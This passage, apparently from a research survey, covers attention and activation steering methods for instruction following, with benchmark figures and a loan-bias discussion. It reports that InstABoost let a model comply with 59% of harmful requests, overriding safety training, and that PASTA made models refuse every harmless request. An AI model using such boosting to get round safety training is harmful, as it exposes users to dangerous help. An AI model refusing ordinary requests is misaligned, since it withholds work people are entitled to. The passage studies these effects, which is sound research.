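An attention head's weights have a fixed total, so giving more to the instruction leaves less for everything else. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, describe this as a competition between the instruction and the rest of the prompt. Adding a bonus B multiplies the instruction's weight by e^B, which makes it harder for other text to override. If B is too large, details the model needs for its answer lose their influence. When they told a model to sound sad and asked it to define art, SpotLight with a high target made the model express sadness without addressing the question.

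Their own method, InstABoost, gives the instruction the same bonus in every head. On Llama-3-8B, it raised success at adopting an emotion from 69% to 88% and at playing an AI persona from 86% to 93%, without a large loss of relevance. It didn't improve results on truthfulness and general questions, where the instruction alone already scored 63%. In jailbreaking tests, the model complied with 59% of harmful requests under InstABoost and none with the written instruction alone, so anyone who can boost an instruction this way can use it to override a model's safety training.

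PASTA failed in the opposite way in Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests. After it strengthened an instruction to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also refused every harmless request, including questions that only sounded dangerous.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) measured the damage on school maths problems with a required answer format. The table shows the percentages of replies with the right format and with the right answer.

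| Method | Right format | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| SpotLight | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| DIRECTER | 99.1 | 86.9 |

In one configuration, SpotLight almost always produced the right format but more than halved the share of right answers. Another configuration kept accuracy at 78.7%. Results on IFEval also depended heavily on the configuration. In Kang and Kim's tests, SpotLight lowered the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction from 73.5% to 59.7% in one configuration and raised it to 76.3% in the other.

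DIRECTER, Kang and Kim's own method, checks each word before accepting the change. It calculates the next word with and without the extra attention, and accepts the new favourite only if the unmodified model also found it plausible:

P(new favourite, without the boost) ≥ β × P(old favourite, without the boost)

Here β is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the new word fails, the program applies the boost to half as many layers and tries again. If nothing passes, it uses the original prediction. This raised the IFEval score to 78.8% and slowed the model by about 16%. Ordinary worked examples did just as well as this method on the maths format but helped much less on IFEval.

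Because of this check, DIRECTER is least able to enforce an instruction to ignore a feature when that feature has made the model most confident. For example, if β is 0.5 and a model gives "refuse" a probability of 95% because of the applicant's gender, no other word can have more than 5%, so DIRECTER would leave the decision unchanged.

More recent work has mainly made these methods faster or more selective. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) presents SEKA, which edits the numbers that go into the attention scores instead of the scores themselves. According to *PRISM-Δ* (2026), SEKA adds almost no computing time, whereas PASTA doesn't work with FlashAttention, a standard technique for speeding up models. *The Safety Operator* (2026) criticises all these methods because they can strengthen an instruction but can't weaken one that is causing harm, such as a safety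 rule that makes a model refuse innocent questions.

The gains in these tests are mostly in format, tone and refusals. It is an open question whether more attention to "ignore the applicant's gender" would make a loan decision depend less on gender. The extra attention would go to a sentence that contains the word "gender", the applicant's gender would still be in the prompt, and less attention would be left for income and debts.

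### Adding an instruction to the activations

A researcher can also leave out the written instruction and add its effect to the activations. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into many thousands of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these directions correspond to recognisable ideas, such as the French language. The method has three steps:

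1. The researchers run 800 texts through the model with and without an instruction such as "Translate the sentence to French". They use six wordings, three of them in other languages, to avoid finding directions that only reflect one phrase.
2. For each direction, they calculate how often it is inactive without the instruction and active with it, and keep the 15 directions that switch on most often.
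3. They add these directions to the activations at the end of a text that contains no instruction.

In symbols, with v for a direction and a for its average strength when the instruction is present:

new activations = old activations + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₅v₁₅

He and colleagues tested Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on translating, summarizing and including a keyword. The models followed the missing instruction completely in a little over 30% of cases. When partial success was counted too, they did almost as well as with a written instruction. That standard is generous, though. In one example, the output introduced a French translation and continued in broken English.

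Using only the direction that seemed most relevant to translation never worked, and using five or fewer directions almost never worked. Success peaked at 15 directions and then declined, presumably because the extra directions added noise. The method worked best in the last layer. Moving it one layer earlier cut the rate of full or partial success from 64% to 33%, and when it was applied in earlier layers, the model tended to repeat itself.

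Activity in the last layer closely affects the choice of the next word, and one of the main directions there raised the scores of words such as "French" and "Paris". Adding that direction may therefore make French words more likely without making the model translate, which would be consistent with the many partial successes. Raising the scores of related words would not help a model follow an instruction to ignore something.

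Changing activations can also damage the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average relevance score of 44.0 with this kind of steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt. Coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. The steering worked well for personality traits but badly for precise formats. Guardieiro and colleagues saw similar damage when they made a model sound sad. The text was readable at a strength of 0.4 but repeated phrases about loss and grief at 0.6.

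Steering a model towards a behaviour is also a different task from removing an influence. The experiment by Karvonen and Marks is more relevant to the bank. They narrowed the gaps in interview rates by editing the activations that differ with race and gender. Their method needs no instruction, but someone has to find the direction for each attribute beforehand, whereas a user can tell a model to ignore anything without that preparation.
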